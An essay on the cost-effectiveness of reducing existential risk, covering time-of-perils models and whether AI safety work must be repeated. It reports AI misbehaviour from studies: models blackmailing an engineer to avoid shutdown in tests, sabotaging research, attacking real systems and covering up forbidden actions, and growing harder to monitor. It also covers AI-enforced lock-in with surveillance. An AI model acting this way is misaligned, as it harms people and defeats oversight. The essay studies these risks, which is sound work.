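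Work whose value is modest by these standards can still do more good than the alternatives. Tarsney's figure of 6 billion QALYs a year makes v equal to 600 billion QALYs. If the risk is 20% per century, a $1 million grant that lowers this century's risk by one in ten million would add 300,000 QALYs, or 30 times what vitamin A supplements achieve. A reduction of one in 100 million, which Greaves and MacAskill assumed for AI, would still do three times as much good as the supplements. A reduction of one in ten billion would add only 300 QALYs, far fewer than the supplements. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable, but *High risk, low reward* allows that some projects may be worth funding for their benefits to people alive today.

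### If the danger passes

The pessimist's best way out, according to Thorstad, is the time of perils hypothesis. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea that a civilisation acquires the power to destroy itself before it has the wisdom to handle it, and either perishes or passes into safety. In the model, the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a lower level, s. A world that has reached safety is worth v(1 − s)/s. Cutting only this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

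f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term covers the perilous centuries and cannot exceed v. The second term covers everything after them. It equals the extra chance of surviving this century, f × r, times the chance of surviving the other perilous centuries, times the value of the safe world.

If the risk is 20% in each of two perilous centuries and one in a million per century after that, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999,999v, or about 16,000v. If the later risk is 1% per century, the same cut is worth about 1.6v. The table gives the value for other cases. Its last row extends Thorstad's figures with the same formula.

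| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v |
| 1 in 1 million | 16,000v | 8,200v | 2,700v | 290v |

The time of perils has to be both short and followed by great safety. Thorstad illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long life awaits, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving Saturday. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die even if they survive Saturday, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

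The formula also implies that a high risk now strengthens the case for reducing it, provided that the danger will soon be over, while a high risk later weakens the case. With two perilous centuries and a later risk of one in a million, the 10% cut is worth about 2,000v if the present risk is 2% and 16,000v if it is 20%. For a perilous period of N centuries, the second term is largest when r equals 1/N.

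A time of perils also narrows the gap between temporary and permanent cuts in risk. If the risk were one in a million in every century, a permanent 10% cut would be worth 111,000v and a temporary one 0.1v. If two perilous centuries came first, the permanent cut would be worth about 107,000v and the temporary one 16,000v. The temporary cut is worth this much only if something else keeps the later risk low.

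Small probabilities enter the calculation through a donor's credence in such a future. A donor who gives 1% credence to the one-in-a-million case, and otherwise expects a 20% risk forever, should value the temporary cut at about 160v, nearly all of it from the safe future. The safe future contributes more than half of the total whenever the donor's credence in it exceeds one in 160,000. At a credence of 50%, the value no longer depends on an unlikely future, but the model doesn't determine which credence is right.

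Thorstad examines three reasons to expect risk to fall and finds all of them too weak to support a drop as large as one from 20% to one in a million, which is a factor of 200,000. One is Ord's hope that humanity will grow wiser, for example by becoming more united. But some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a world government would have at most 20 times as many people to protect as they do. Another is space settlement, but this would mainly reduce natural risks, as Tarsney also noted, and Ord puts these at only one in 10,000 over the next century.

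An economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner is stronger. In his model, existential risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they move workers and research into safety. If safety work is effective enough, the risk may rise for some centuries but then falls exponentially towards zero. Thorstad objects that the risks from AI and engineered pathogens come from technology more than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that deflects asteroids from the Earth could also steer them towards it. The argument also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, but each country would prefer that others pay.

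Like Tarsney's doubts about the time of perils, these objections don't show that the risk will stay level. In a footnote, Thorstad also sets aside the argument that matters most here, that advanced AI itself could end the time of perils.

### Three alleged mistakes

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) argues that well-known estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are many orders of magnitude too high. The paper mostly sets aside the possibility that we live in a "time of perils", a period of high risk that will fall steeply if we survive it, so its corrections apply fully only if risk will not fall in this way.

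One alleged mistake is to treat the risk over all of future history as something we can change directly. Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth at any time for a billion years, a total of 10^16 lives, and calculates that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad points out that the risk per century must be below about two in a million for humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years. This is roughly 100,000 times lower than the pessimists' 20%. Present generations can't make their descendants keep the risk that low, and a single generation that runs a 10% risk adds about as much risk as 100,000 generations that each run a risk of one in a million.

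How much this lowers Bostrom's figure depends on the risk in later centuries. Suppose we cut this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point without changing the risk in any other century. If the risk is 20% in every century, the cut adds 50 lives in expectation, which is two million times less than Bostrom's figure. If this is the only perilous century and the later risk is one in a million per century, the cut adds about 10 million lives, a tenth of his figure. Bostrom's calculation is therefore roughly right for someone who expects the risk to fall that low soon.

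Another alleged mistake is to ignore background risk, the risks that a project doesn't reduce. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate for biosecurity assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years with 10 billion people. In one of their three models, the risk of biological extinction is between 5 and 14 in 100,000 per century, and spending $250 billion to remove 1% of that risk costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculated the cost with other extinction risks included, first for a project that lowers biological risk in every century and then for one that lowers it only in this century.

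| Total extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year if the project works in every century | Cost if it works only this century |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| 20% | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per life-year, so biosecurity is less cost-effective than they are in three of the four cases. The correction weakens the case for AI risk work less, because AI may account for a large share of the total risk. If AI contributed 10 percentage points of a 20% risk, spending the same $250 billion to remove 1% of the AI risk in this century alone would cost $50 per life-year. Thorstad's formula assumes that the money would achieve this reduction, which may not be true.

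The last alleged mistake, common in estimates of the future's size, is to multiply the number of people a region could support by how long it could support them. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then shrink. Geruso and Spears extended these trends with a long-run fertility rate of 1.66 births per woman and found that only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe, compared with 50 million billion in William MacAskill's illustration of a long future on Earth.

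If 25 billion people are still to come, a grant that lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten million adds 2,500 future lives in expectation, compared with about 333 lives from $1 million of vitamin A supplements. A reduction of one in 100 million adds only 250. With a future this small, the comparison depends on how much the grant lowers the risk, because there are too few future people to make up for an ineffective project. The projection assumes that present fertility trends will continue for centuries, but advanced AI could change them. Thorstad notes that populations of digital minds programmed to value expansion might come much closer than humans to filling the space available.

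Slower settlement of space would also reduce the value of survival. If colonists take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on to a star five light years away, the yearly risk at which Tarsney's low-end grant breaks even falls from 0.000135 to 0.0000145.

### Twenty combinations of risk and growth

The models so far work in whole centuries, which is too coarse for AI policy. A law that restricts computing power might last five years before a new government repeals it. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for Rethink Priorities, rebuilt the model in years and let the duration of the risk reduction vary. (In the report, "persistence" means this duration, not the persistence of the difference.)

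The report combines four patterns of risk with five patterns of value. The risk can be constant, follow a "time of perils" pattern, pass through two dangerous periods with a calm one between them, or decay exponentially. The value of each year can stay constant, grow with the first, second or third power of time, or rise rapidly to a ceiling. In a worked example, the yearly risk starts at 0.22%, equivalent to 20% over a century, and drops to 0.01% after 100 years. Halving the risk for five years raises the expected future from 5,116.5 to 5,145.2 years, a gain of almost 29 years of a world like ours.

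For the main results, Muñoz Morán used a much smaller cut, which removes one ten-thousandth of the existing risk. The table shows the value of this cut for three of the 20 combinations, measured in years of the world as it was in 2023.

| How long the cut lasts | Constant risk, constant value | Time of perils, constant value | Time of perils, cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0001 | 0.0018 | 10,900 |
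| 5 years | 0.0005 | 0.0089 | 54,600 |
| 50 years | 0.0047 | 0.088 | 546,000 |
| 500 years | 0.030 | 0.21 | 1.3 million |
| 2,000 years | 0.044 | 0.31 | 2.0 million |

Each extra year of protection adds less than the one before, because humanity is less likely to survive to benefit from it. Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions reduce risk for more than 50 years, since politics and technology change. Somebody else might have taken the same action a few years later, in which case only the years in between count. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, a summary of the work, tentatively concludes that reducing risk has great value only if the reduction is relatively persistent, and that such persistence could be implausible.

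The numbers support this only in part. Extending the cut in risk from one year to 2,000 years multiplies its value by about 440 in the first column and 185 in the last. But what happens to risk and value after the action ends matters far more than how long the action works. For a five-year cut, the most favourable combination of the two is worth about 100 million times as much as the least favourable. A second dangerous period later on lowers the cut's value by only about a fifth in most of these cases.

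Even the least favourable five-year figure, 0.0005 years, is worth 3.4 million QALYs, based on a world total of about 6.8 billion QALYs in 2023. Gaining that many through vitamin A supplements would cost about $340 million. A donor who could remove one ten-thousandth of extinction risk for five years for less than that would do more good than by funding supplements, even if the future were neither safe nor growing.

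Rethink Priorities also reports that the value is finite in all 20 combinations, even in a universe that never ends, and infers that a minuscule credence in one of them won't outweigh the rest. This holds only if the credence is small enough. The values span a range of 100 million to one, so a credence of one in a million in the best case would still contribute about 100 times as much as near-certainty in the worst.

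### Whether AI could end the time of perils

Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, including a one in ten chance from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours). If the AI risk vanished and the remaining 7% or so recurred every century, humanity could expect to last only about another dozen centuries. A very long future therefore requires reducing the other risks too. Many people who work on AI risk expect aligned AI to do this.

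Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, another Rethink Priorities report, broke this view down into 18 premises that it may need:

- **Present risk.** Developers will be able to build and afford AI systems that plan strategically, and will have strong incentives to deploy them. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones. Some misaligned systems will be deployed and seek power, and some of those will permanently disempower humanity. Other risks are substantial but won't kill us before aligned AI arrives.
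- **Later risk.** Aligned AI can solve the other existential risks and stop misaligned AI. It stays aligned indefinitely, no bad actor ever controls it, and no unknown dangers are waiting.
- **The value of the future.** Aligned AI produces a great deal of value. Human lives will be good, and animal lives not too bad. Digital minds matter morally and their lives won't be too bad either. We won't meet aliens.
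- **Ethics.** The value of a world is the sum of the value of the lives in it, and future lives count for nearly as much as present ones.

Bernard doesn't defend a number for each premise but thinks it reasonable to have low credence that all of them are true. Anyone who relied on this argument alone would have to base their decisions on probabilities below 1%. If all the premises were necessary and independent, the conclusion would be about 0.0004% likely with a credence of 50% in each, 0.56% likely with 75%, and 15% likely with 90%.

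Bernard warns against taking such products seriously, for good reasons. The premises are correlated, since an AI capable of solving the other existential risks is also more likely to be able to stop a misaligned AI. Some premises are also unnecessary, and Bernard agreed with a commenter that the argument works even if AI is the only serious risk. In the same discussion, Bernard said that only four broad claims are needed: high risk now, much lower risk later, a long and valuable future, and an ethics that gives that future great weight. Someone who is 75% confident in each of these, and treats them as independent, gets 32% rather than 0.56%, so the result depends heavily on how many premises the argument is divided into.

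Multiplying the probabilities of all the premises can also count the chance of a catastrophe twice. Several premises about present risk together amount to a prediction that an AI catastrophe will happen, but the case for AI risk work needs only a substantial chance of one. A donor who has already put that chance at 10% shouldn't multiply by it again when asking whether survival would lead to lasting safety. If all the premises have a joint probability of 1%, and the chance of catastrophe contributes a factor of 10%, the other premises have a joint probability of 10%.

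Bernard is least confident in the claims about later risk, especially the claim that AI could drastically reduce all other risks and stay aligned almost indefinitely. Bernard thought the least plausible premise was that there are no unknown dangers. These doubts are harder to settle than the arithmetic, because they concern the drop in risk that accounts for the difference between 1.6v and 16,000v.

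*The discount rate is not zero*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that old threats linger, new ones keep appearing and dangerous technology becomes easier to obtain. It estimated that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years. The researcher Carl Shulman, who is much more optimistic, replied in the comments that the yearly risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. In his view, wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases. Countries outside a nuclear war could survive the nuclear winter, local production would make economies easier to rebuild, and settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth. Aligned AI would block misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of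 years.

Shulman puts the chance of reaching such a state above 50%. If a donor agrees and expects two perilous centuries, each with a 20% risk of extinction, the chance that an averted extinction leads to lasting safety is at least 40%, compared with the 1 in 100 assumed for the illustrative $1 million grant. The long-term value of the work would then no longer depend on an unlikely future.

Another commenter doubted that aligned AI could fend off misaligned AI more than 99.9% of the time and suggested a lasting extinction risk of 1% to 5% per century from this source alone. The reply was that a solar system already full of aligned AI would leave a rogue system no spare energy to grow. The rogue system would also face trillions of law-abiding systems for every human alive today, so the risk would be nearer one in a million per century. If there are two perilous centuries with a 20% risk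 each, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.3v if the later risk is 5% per century, 1.6v if it is 1%, and 16,000v if it is one in a million. Neither side had data. The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that the law-abiding systems are trustworthy and stay so, which is the premise Bernard found fragile.

Another objection in the same discussion is that lowering the risk in a dangerous period may only delay the disaster. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction in the next ten years and practically none after that. A project could remove all the risk from those ten years and still achieve almost nothing, if extinction came one second after they ended. With 10 billion people alive, the extra second would add a total of 317 years of human life. The time of perils formula rules this case out by assuming that humanity faces only the lower level of risk once it gets through the perilous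 centuries. The formula fits AI only if researchers can finish the work of making AI safe, and don't have to start again with every new generation of systems.

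## Whether AI safety work has to be done once or repeatedly

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes step risks from state risks. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from moving into a new state and ends when the move is complete, like the risk of crossing a frozen lake. A state risk comes from being in a state and adds up for as long as the state lasts. Asteroid impacts are a state risk. If nobody can deflect asteroids, the chance that one of a given size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one does by 2029.

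A project that halves a step risk doesn't have to be repeated once the step is over. A state risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century, so people have to keep working to reduce it or find a way out of the state. In the models of Thorstad and others, even a temporary cut in risk can be enormously valuable if AI is a step risk and the period after it is safe, but not if the danger continues indefinitely.

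AI safety has features of both a one-time problem and a repeated one. Humanity will build its first systems that are more capable than people only once, but developers will probably keep building new ones afterwards. Suppose each new generation carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. The chance of getting through 20 generations is only 36%. If instead the first generation carries a 5% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of getting through all of them is about 90%, however many there are, which is comparable to facing a single risk of about 10%. The risk has to fall quickly, though. If it drops to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its first level, and so on, the chance of survival is 69% after 1,000 generations and keeps falling towards zero.

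So AI safety work can recur and still resemble a single transition, as long as each round makes the next one much safer.

### How the first aligned systems could help with the next

The usual argument for a single transition is that people only have to align one generation of highly capable systems, which then do most of the research needed to align their successors. The same systems also guard against misaligned AI and other threats, as in the time of perils story that Bernard examined. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how automated researchers could do a huge amount of work on methods for evaluating AI systems, including methods for detecting scheming (when an AI system hides its real aims), and could help automate further research.

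*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a small test of such a handover. They had Claude Sonnet 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, align an early version of a slightly stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The early version had received some initial training with alignment in mind, but not most of the training Anthropic gives its released models. Sonnet 5 could write new training data but could not change the training method. It had to reduce ten kinds of failure at the same time, including deception, power seeking and flattering agreement with users. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

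This is evidence that a weaker model can help to align a stronger one. But the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, and the researchers knew in advance which ten failures to look for. Chen and colleagues point out that an automated researcher has nothing to work with when a failure is so new or rare that nobody has built a test for it. They also worry that some failures may appear only when a system works on its own for days, which would make each experiment slow, while feedback on capabilities would be easier to get. Alignment could then improve with every generation and still fall further behind capabilities.

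A chain of handovers might also pass on mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think (2026)* argues that AI-run research on tasks that are hard to supervise will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. Copies of the same model share weights, training and data, so they tend to make the same errors, and a thousand studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one. An overall judgement that a system is safe could be catastrophically wrong even if no single piece of evidence is. Human research has such errors too, but the paper argues that they will be harder to find in automated work. If so, the risk might not halve with each generation, because the systems checking the next generation would miss the same errors as the systems that trained it.

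Humanity might face further dangers even after a successful handover. Bernard lists some possible futures in which aligned AI speeds up other risky technologies, such as bioengineering, and others in which it helps humanity through one dangerous period but another follows.

### New failures and new developers

AI safety work may have to be repeated because training that is enough for one generation of models may not cover the situations the next one faces. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour consisted of ordinary conversations. That had been enough for models that people mainly chatted with, but the new models could also act, by reading emails and using software tools. In fictional tests, some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's researchers concluded that this happened mainly because the safety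 training had not taught the models how to behave in such situations.

Good behaviour in current AI systems may be a poor guide to how later ones will behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones.

Safety work may also have to be repeated because one developer's success doesn't make other developers' systems safe. Open-weight models provide the clearest measure of how soon others catch up. Their developers publish the numerical values that determine how the models behave, so anyone with enough computing power can run and retrain them. Retraining may remove a model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies.

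*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index that combines many capability tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. A publicly available closed model had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag at release has shown no steady trend since 2024. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo.

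Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar result using the length of the software tasks that models can complete. It estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, so at any given time the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag at about four months.

If a leading company trains a model with a dangerous ability and keeps it under control, the world may have only three to six months before anyone can download a model with similar general capabilities. The true delay could be longer because, as Raschka notes, companies may reach a given level privately before they release anything. A general capability index also doesn't measure the specific abilities that would make a catastrophe possible.

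How much this lag matters depends on what the leading company can do with its lead. If aligned systems could build strong defences in three months, a short lead might be enough for the transition to happen only once. If defences take years to build, many developers will pass through the dangerous stage separately, and each will have to do so safely. The lag supports the case for repeated safety work only if defences take years, and nobody has yet tested either assumption.

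### When someone else would have found the result

If safety work has to be done repeatedly, many people will be doing it, and much of what one team discovers would have been discovered later by another. A grant that pays for such a discovery deserves credit only for making it happen sooner.

Suppose that AI creates a 1% risk of catastrophe each year and that a certain safety result would remove that risk. Without a grant, other researchers would find the result one month later. The grant therefore removes one month of risk, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by a twelfth of a percentage point, or about 0.08 percentage points. The table shows how the reduction depends on the delay.

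| How much later others would have found the result | Reduction in the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 month | 0.08 percentage points |
| 1 year | 1 percentage point |
| 10 years | 9.6 percentage points |
| 50 years | 39.5 percentage points |

A grant that brings the result forward by only a month gets a small fraction of the credit it would get if nobody else found the result for 50 years. But a 0.08 percentage point reduction in risk is about 1 in 1,200, more than 8,000 times the one in ten million that Todd's estimate implies for $1 million. A grant would match that estimate by bringing the result forward by five minutes. The example is generous, since no known result would remove the whole hazard, and a discovery made before dangerous systems exist doesn't reduce the risk until they do.

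Displacement makes the grant less likely to make a lasting difference, but doesn't shorten that difference, so avoiding a catastrophe may still matter forever. In about 1,199 cases out of 1,200, no catastrophe would have happened during the extra month, and the grant makes little difference once others would have caught up. In the remaining case, the catastrophe would have happened before others caught up, and if it had caused extinction, nobody would have been left to find the result.

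With a deadline, the reasoning is different but the answer may be the same. Suppose the danger is a single transition with a 10% risk, and the safety result removes this risk only if it arrives before the transition. Getting the result one month earlier helps only if it would otherwise have come in the month just after the transition. If the result is equally likely to come in any month of a ten-year period that includes the transition, the chance of this is 1 in 120, so the expected reduction in risk is again about 0.08 percentage points.

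When it is uncertain how soon others would do the same work, an unlikely long delay can account for most of the work's expected value. A donor might be 99% sure that others would find a result a month later, but think there is a 1% chance that nobody else would find it for 50 years. The expected reduction in risk is about 0.48 percentage points, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the 1% chance.

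Some kinds of safety research may now be displaced very quickly. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours devising ways to reduce failures such as deception in small language models. Teams of AI agents worked on the same problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people offered ideas, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass it. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

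The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison also covers only failures that researchers can already measure, and Chen and colleagues still expect people to choose or build the tests. A donor who worries about displacement therefore has some reason to pay for finding new failures and ways to measure them, rather than improving scores on existing tests.

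### Whether methods carry over to new situations

Safety methods stay useful for longer if they work in situations their designers did not foresee. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic after the blackmail tests, in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in three fictional scenarios.

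Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

In another set of examples, which looked quite different from the tests, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice, without facing any temptation itself. Training on these examples achieved the same improvement as the large set with 1/28 as much data, and the resulting model also did better on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written statement of how it should behave, the rate was 19%.

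In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about that statement and on stories about AI systems that behave well. A large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though few of the stories resembled the tests. The benefits also lasted through a later stage of training, in which a small Claude model learned by trial and error. Training directly on scenarios like the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on the separate audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

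These results favour the view that safety work can build on itself, since teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour seems to help in situations the training never mentions. Anthropic has used the methods on every model it has released since Opus 4.5. But most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how the methods work as models grow. They also warn that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't cover. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the original models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training.

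*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from another team at the same company, is less encouraging. It reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that were not allowed. The team, which studies the internal workings of models, used to pursue a long-term plan to understand neural networks completely. It now concentrates more on research it expects to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it needs to investigate incidents like these.

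Lindsey also describes a safety method that is becoming less useful. Developers often look for signs of trouble by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise finds in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor (2026)* that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The interpretability team hopes to compensate by inspecting models' internal activity directly, which means replacing one method with another as the models change.

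### Why a short record is weak evidence of permanence

A method's past success puts only a loose limit on how often it will fail. Suppose a method works on ten generations of models in a row, and has the same independent chance of failing on each. At 95% confidence, this record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 26% per generation. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. Humanity would have to survive for about 300 million years to establish by track record alone that the risk of extinction is below one in a million per century.

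Even these figures are too optimistic, because later generations will be more capable than the ones on which the method succeeded. The tests also measure failures less serious than an AI system permanently taking control from humanity. When Kutasov and colleagues published their results in May 2026, they judged that models were not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to pose a catastrophic risk. Nobody has yet observed a safety method restrain a system that could permanently take control.

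The short life of a safety method is equally weak evidence against its having lasting effects, because a safeguard that soon becomes useless can still prevent extinction. Experiments on current models can help estimate the chance of getting through a dangerous transition, but whether the outcome would then last depends on what advanced AI could do to preserve it.

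## Engineering arguments that AI could fix an outcome for millions of years

Rulers who wanted their arrangements to last forever have always failed because they died, their successors wanted something different, or someone overthrew them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these obstacles. They use AGI to mean AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, which does not require superintelligence.

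The argument has three steps. First, AGI would make it possible to keep a detailed record of almost any set of values without losing any of it. Second, with enough investment, someone could build an institution, made up of AI systems, that faithfully acts on those values. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

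They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable. They consider the first and third steps solid and the second less certain. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve it by giving up growth and invention altogether. Staying stable for a trillion years is harder, but leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could do it, and that the arguments justify a probability of at least 20%.

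### Storing values without errors

Writing preserves only part of what its writers thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology creates. A digital mind could answer such questions, such as an emulation of a human brain or an AI system that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with an institution's founders.

Computers sometimes corrupt the data they store, but they can correct these errors by comparing several copies. Suppose a digital mind takes up 10 trillion bits, about the size of a large AI model, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year. Once a year, a computer compares the copies and resets every bit to the majority value. With three copies, a bit ends up wrong only if at least two of its copies flip in the same year, which has a chance of about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. With seven copies,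 at least four would have to flip, and the chance is about 35 × (10⁻⁶)⁴, or 3.5 × 10⁻²³.

| Copies | Expected wrong bits after a million years | After a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 trillion | 5 trillion |
| 3 | 30 million | 30 billion |
| 5 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 7 | 0.00035 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.0000000013 | 0.0000013 |

A single copy of stored data eventually becomes noise, with half its bits wrong. Each extra pair of copies cuts the number of errors by a factor of roughly 300,000, so nine copies would probably last a billion years without an error. Modern error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage. Similar methods protect calculations, and the extra hardware they need grows only with the logarithm of the calculation's length.

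This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, but a meteorite that hits a computer damages every bit at once, so the institution would keep its copies far apart. If it had ten sites, each with an independent 1% yearly chance of destruction, and rebuilt any lost site from the others within the year, the chance of losing all ten in one year would be one in 10²⁰. A single event that could destroy all ten would be a much greater risk, even if its yearly chance were only one in a million. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy such a record.

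### AI systems that stay loyal

A perfect record of values is useless if the AI systems that act on it have other aims. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved the alignment problem, but they think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it. Human-level systems would be enough. A dominant institution could ban unaligned competitors, so its engineers could use slow and expensive methods. Small errors would also matter less. For example, a system that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction has to stop every serious violation, but it doesn't have to judge borderline cases exactly as the institution's founders would.

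Even if an AI system starts out aligned, its goals might change as it processes new information. Error correction might not prevent this, because it only ensures that the system processes data correctly. Human values seem hard to separate from habits, intuitions and beliefs about the world, and the same may be true of an AI's values. The concepts that define a goal can also shift. For example, a system with the goal of preserving democracy might gradually change what it counts as democracy.

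Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to prevent such drift. For an important decision, the institution could start up fresh copies of the original mind, brief them on the facts in different orders and compare their conclusions. If an AI engineer worked on a problem for years, copies that had spent much less time on it would have to approve each of its designs. The institution could also test its systems in simulated crises. Supervisors would also need to inspect a system's internal calculations, because it might misbehave only when it sees something the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a very large number. As a last resort, the institution could avoid philosophy and new technology altogether, so that it never had to apply its values to a case its founders had not considered.

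With all these options, Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could more likely than not eliminate practically any internal drift it wanted to. They support this with argument, not experiments. Their case is weakest for drift that affects every copy in the same way. If each of 101 copies has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority will almost never be wrong. But if a misleading new argument persuades all of them, voting won't correct the error. Less-informed copies could veto the conclusion, but they would also veto some good ideas. Inspection may be difficult as well, since the UK's AI Security Institute finds that current models are becoming harder to monitor. But an institution with no competitors could choose models that are easy to inspect, even if they were less capable.

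The remedies also raise an ethical problem. If AI systems have morally important interests, an institution that constantly resets and tests them might itself be a moral catastrophe. Finnveden and colleagues leave this question open, partly because they also want to know what unscrupulous people could do.

### Defence against disasters, rebels and rivals

Natural disasters threaten AI systems less than they threaten people. The main danger from a large asteroid or volcanic eruption is dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops, but computers can run on nuclear power. Biological diseases can't infect computers. The ageing Sun will end complex life on Earth in one or two billion years, but by then the institution could have moved to a few nearby stars.

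Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or police change sides. An institution with loyal AI soldiers and police wouldn't face such defections, and it could watch everyone else. In 2022, renting roughly enough computing power to match a human brain cost $10 an hour. At that price, one AI guard for each of 8 billion people would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times the world's output. But computing has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper every decade, and a hundredfold fall would bring the cost to $7 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that such extreme surveillance would be necessary, since it might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving to settle space. They are least sure about hacking, because a single attack might do more damage in a centralised world.

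The argument about rivals is the least informative part because it starts from an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Keeping that dominance is much easier than gaining it, and how likely anyone is to gain it is a separate question.

### How a temporary advantage could become permanent

Finnveden and colleagues give some reasons to expect lock-in, though likelihood is not their main subject. If society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within a thousand years. This gives little evidence about whether an action taken today has lasting effects, since a lock-in 900 years from now would preserve whatever values were dominant then. Their other reasons concern the period soon after AGI, when AI could speed up technological and political change so much that leaders would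 need unusually stable institutions just to survive for a normal lifetime. Once these institutions existed, making them last longer might take little extra effort.

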